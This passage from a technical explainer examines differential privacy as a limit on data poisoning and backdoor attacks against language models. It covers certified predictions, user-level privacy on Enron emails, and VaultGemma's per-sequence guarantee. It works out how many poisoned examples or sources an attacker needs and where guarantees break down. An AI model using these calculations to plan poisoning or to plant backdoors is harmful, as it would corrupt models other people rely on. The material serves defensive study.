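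Differences between honest people can wipe out this advantage. Qiao and Valiant proved that no method can reliably get the error below 2η, because honest people might all differ from the truth in the same direction. If η is 0.05, the minimum error is 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 error from hostile batches. Their matching method also works only if fewer than one batch in 900 is hostile, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible words. Follow-up work such as *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) looks for faster methods and still allows honest users to differ slightly.

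### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can change the trained model. Researchers designed it to stop models from revealing personal data, but the limit also applies when the data is poisoned, and it doesn't require honest sources to resemble each other.

The definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one unit. Training must involve some randomness, so each set leads to a range of possible models. For every set S of possible models,

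P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means one unit has less influence, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual training method, DP-SGD, calculates how each example would change the model at each step, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the combined result.

Suppose the unit is one example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Adding one poisoned example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. Each further example can multiply it by at most the same factor again, so k examples can multiply it by at most e^(0.1k). In general, changing k units instead of one multiplies ε by k, which is called the group rule.

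| Poisoned examples | Largest factor | An outcome that had a 1% chance | An outcome that had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | 22,000 | no limit | 2.2% |

One source with 100 examples therefore falls in the last row. But if the same ε = 0.1 applied to each source, one hostile source could multiply the probability by at most 1.1, and it would take ten to reach 2.7. As with a partition vote, the protection depends on whether the guarantee applies to each example or each source.

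The failure allowance grows too. For k units it becomes

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, 100 examples raise it to 21%.

#### What an attacker has to spend

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to derive a minimum number of poisoned examples. They score each possible model by how far it is from what the attacker wants. To divide the average score by τ, the attacker must change at least (1/ε) × ln τ examples, rounded up, where inserting, deleting or altering an example counts as one change. At ε = 0.1, halving the average score takes at least seven changes, and reducing it to a hundredth takes at least 47.

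With δ = 0, the attacker can never bring a positive cost down to zero. A positive δ removes that guarantee. For example, if the average cost starts at half its maximum, ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, the proof no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker can change 109 examples.

Ma and colleagues then attacked small private models to see how close they could get to these limits. On a toy dataset of 317 points, changing ten achieved little, but the attacks grew stronger as the number rose from 20 to 100. In another test, they had some success making a model give a poor wine a high rating by changing the data for 100 of 1,598 wines (6.3%). All of the attacks fell short of the theoretical limits. The experiments don't show whether this is because the attacks could be better or because the models are better protected than the theory guarantees.

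### From privacy to certified predictions

A developer can also use privacy to certify a single prediction against poisoning. Suppose the developer trains many private models on the same data, each with new random noise, and 95% of them label a photograph "cat" and 5% "dog". With ε = 0.1 per example and δ = 0, poisoning k examples can raise the share for "dog" to at most 0.05 × e^(0.1k). This stays below half for up to 23 examples, so most models would still label the photograph "cat". If the privacy guarantee were per source, the same calculation would cover 23 poisoned sources, however many examples each contained.

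*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops a more precise version that replaces the single pair of ε and δ with a curve giving the smallest δ that holds for each ε. It also checks each mixture of insertions and deletions separately, which takes R + 1 checks for a budget of R examples but gives stronger certificates than one bound for all mixtures. The paper corrects an earlier analysis that did not fully account for how the influence of a group of poisoned examples grows with its size. The developer still has to train many models to estimate the shares.

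The same method can describe DPA. Choosing one of the 250 models at random is a random training method, and the chance that 30 poisoned insertions affect the chosen model is at most 30 in 250, or 12%. In the vote of 150 to 90, "cat" has 60% and "dog" 36%. Moving 12 points from "cat" to "dog" produces a tie at 48%, as in the original proof. For a plain vote, the privacy calculation gives no better result than that proof, but it also works when the vote is combined with random noise added to the test image. One certificate then covers backdoor attacks in which the attacker poisons the training data and also makes a small change to the test image.

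The budget in these certificates is a number of training examples. If all the examples from a source were assigned to the same partition, the 12% would be the effect of 30 hostile sources.

*Abstract Gradient Training* uses the connection in the opposite direction. It first proves that changing some examples can't alter a prediction, then uses that stability to add less noise when releasing the prediction privately. Its guarantees are also stated in numbers of examples.

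### Privacy per user

To make the guarantee count sources, the developer changes the definition of neighbouring training sets. Under user-level privacy, neighbours D and D′ differ by everything one user contributed. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of achieving user-level privacy.

One way to protect all of a user's records is to cap the number kept from each user, then add enough noise to hide a group of that size. The other is to draw a batch of users at each training step, average the changes computed from several of each user's records, and limit the size of each user's average before adding noise. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that a user then has the same influence on a training step as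 a single example has in ordinary private training.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. Each sender wrote between one and 5,049 of the 240,173 training records, with a median of two and a mean of 13.2. The next table shows results for the capping method. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The last column applies the definition of privacy to one hostile sender, ignoring δ.

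| Privacy per sender | Perplexity, cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 | Largest factor for one hostile sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 | 2.7 |
| ε = 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 | 20 |
| ε = 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 | 3,000 |
| No privacy | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 | no limit |

A cap of two records per sender keeps at most about 36,000 of the 240,000 records, and even without noise it gives higher perplexity than a cap of ten. A larger cap keeps more data but needs more noise to hide each sender, which is why a cap of five works best at ε = 1 and a cap of ten at ε = 8.

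The last column is discouraging for defense against poisoning. At ε = 8, the most accurate of the private settings, a single hostile sender could in theory make an unlikely outcome 3,000 times more likely. At ε = 1 the protection is useful against one sender, but five senders, or one person with five accounts, could make such an outcome 148 times more likely. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data. On a collection of book summaries, with each book as the unit and a cap of ten, perplexity rose only from 25.62 without privacy to 27.31 at ε = 1.

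A cap can reduce a source's influence even without added noise. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether an attacker could tell if a model had trained on a particular user's documents. The attack scored 77% on a collection of news articles when each user had 100 documents, where 50% means guessing. With five documents per user, it did little better than guessing. This measures how visible a user is in the model, which is related to but different from how much that user could poison it.

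Limiting each user's influence during training can give better results than a cap, but it is harder to build. *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024) summarises a comparison by Charles and colleagues in which the training-time limit tended to do better when the privacy requirement was strict or computing power was plentiful. To use it, the developer has to carry user IDs through the whole data pipeline and rewrite the sampling and training code. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), none of the well-known libraries for private training offered it ready-made, whereas a cap works with existing software.

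Chua and colleagues also tested a newer algorithm with the best theoretical guarantee. It removes users whose suggested changes are far from everyone else's, and gives no useful result if the changes within a batch differ too much. Like the filter for hostile sources, it relies on all records coming from one distribution. They concluded that this assumption could be too restrictive for real users.

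### VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of tokens

When it came out in 2025, Google's one-billion-parameter VaultGemma was the largest openly released language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

A sequence may contain only part of a document, or text from several websites, because the developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together. They also sampled some documents repeatedly, up to seven times in the worst case, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. One sequence can multiply an outcome's probability by at most e², or about 7.4, but a page that fills one sequence and appears seven times could multiply it by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

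Under the simple group rule, the guarantee becomes meaningless at 13 sequences, because the failure allowance then exceeds 100%. More careful accounting for DP-SGD would raise that number. But the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier backdoor experiments would fill far more than 13 sequences, and a single website can supply thousands.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge this limit in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model. They write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. This is desirable in a model meant to learn common knowledge without revealing private details, but it doesn't protect against a false claim repeated across many pages. They chose the sequence as the unit of privacy because it suited their mixture of data, and say that user-level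 privacy would be better where the developer can clearly match data to users.

An independent test of memorisation illustrates the difference. Google's developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in The Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with a similar recipe but no privacy. The result doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. (The Pile isn't VaultGemma's training set, so nobody outside Google knows how often the model saw each passage.)

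Even this per-sequence guarantee came with a large drop in performance. VaultGemma scored 11.24% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.75% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size with a newer design and no privacy guarantee. Its developers judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), its answers also scored lower for factual accuracy, averaging 43.2% against 51.9% on questions about AI and 39.5% against 50.4% on science.

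Extending VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 from each sequence to a website with 100 sequences would require ε = 0.02 per sequence under the simple group rule. The developer could instead cap each site's contribution, or limit its influence during training as Chua and colleagues did for email senders. They only fine-tuned a model an eighth of VaultGemma's size, so their experiments give little indication of how much this would degrade a language model trained from scratch on the web.
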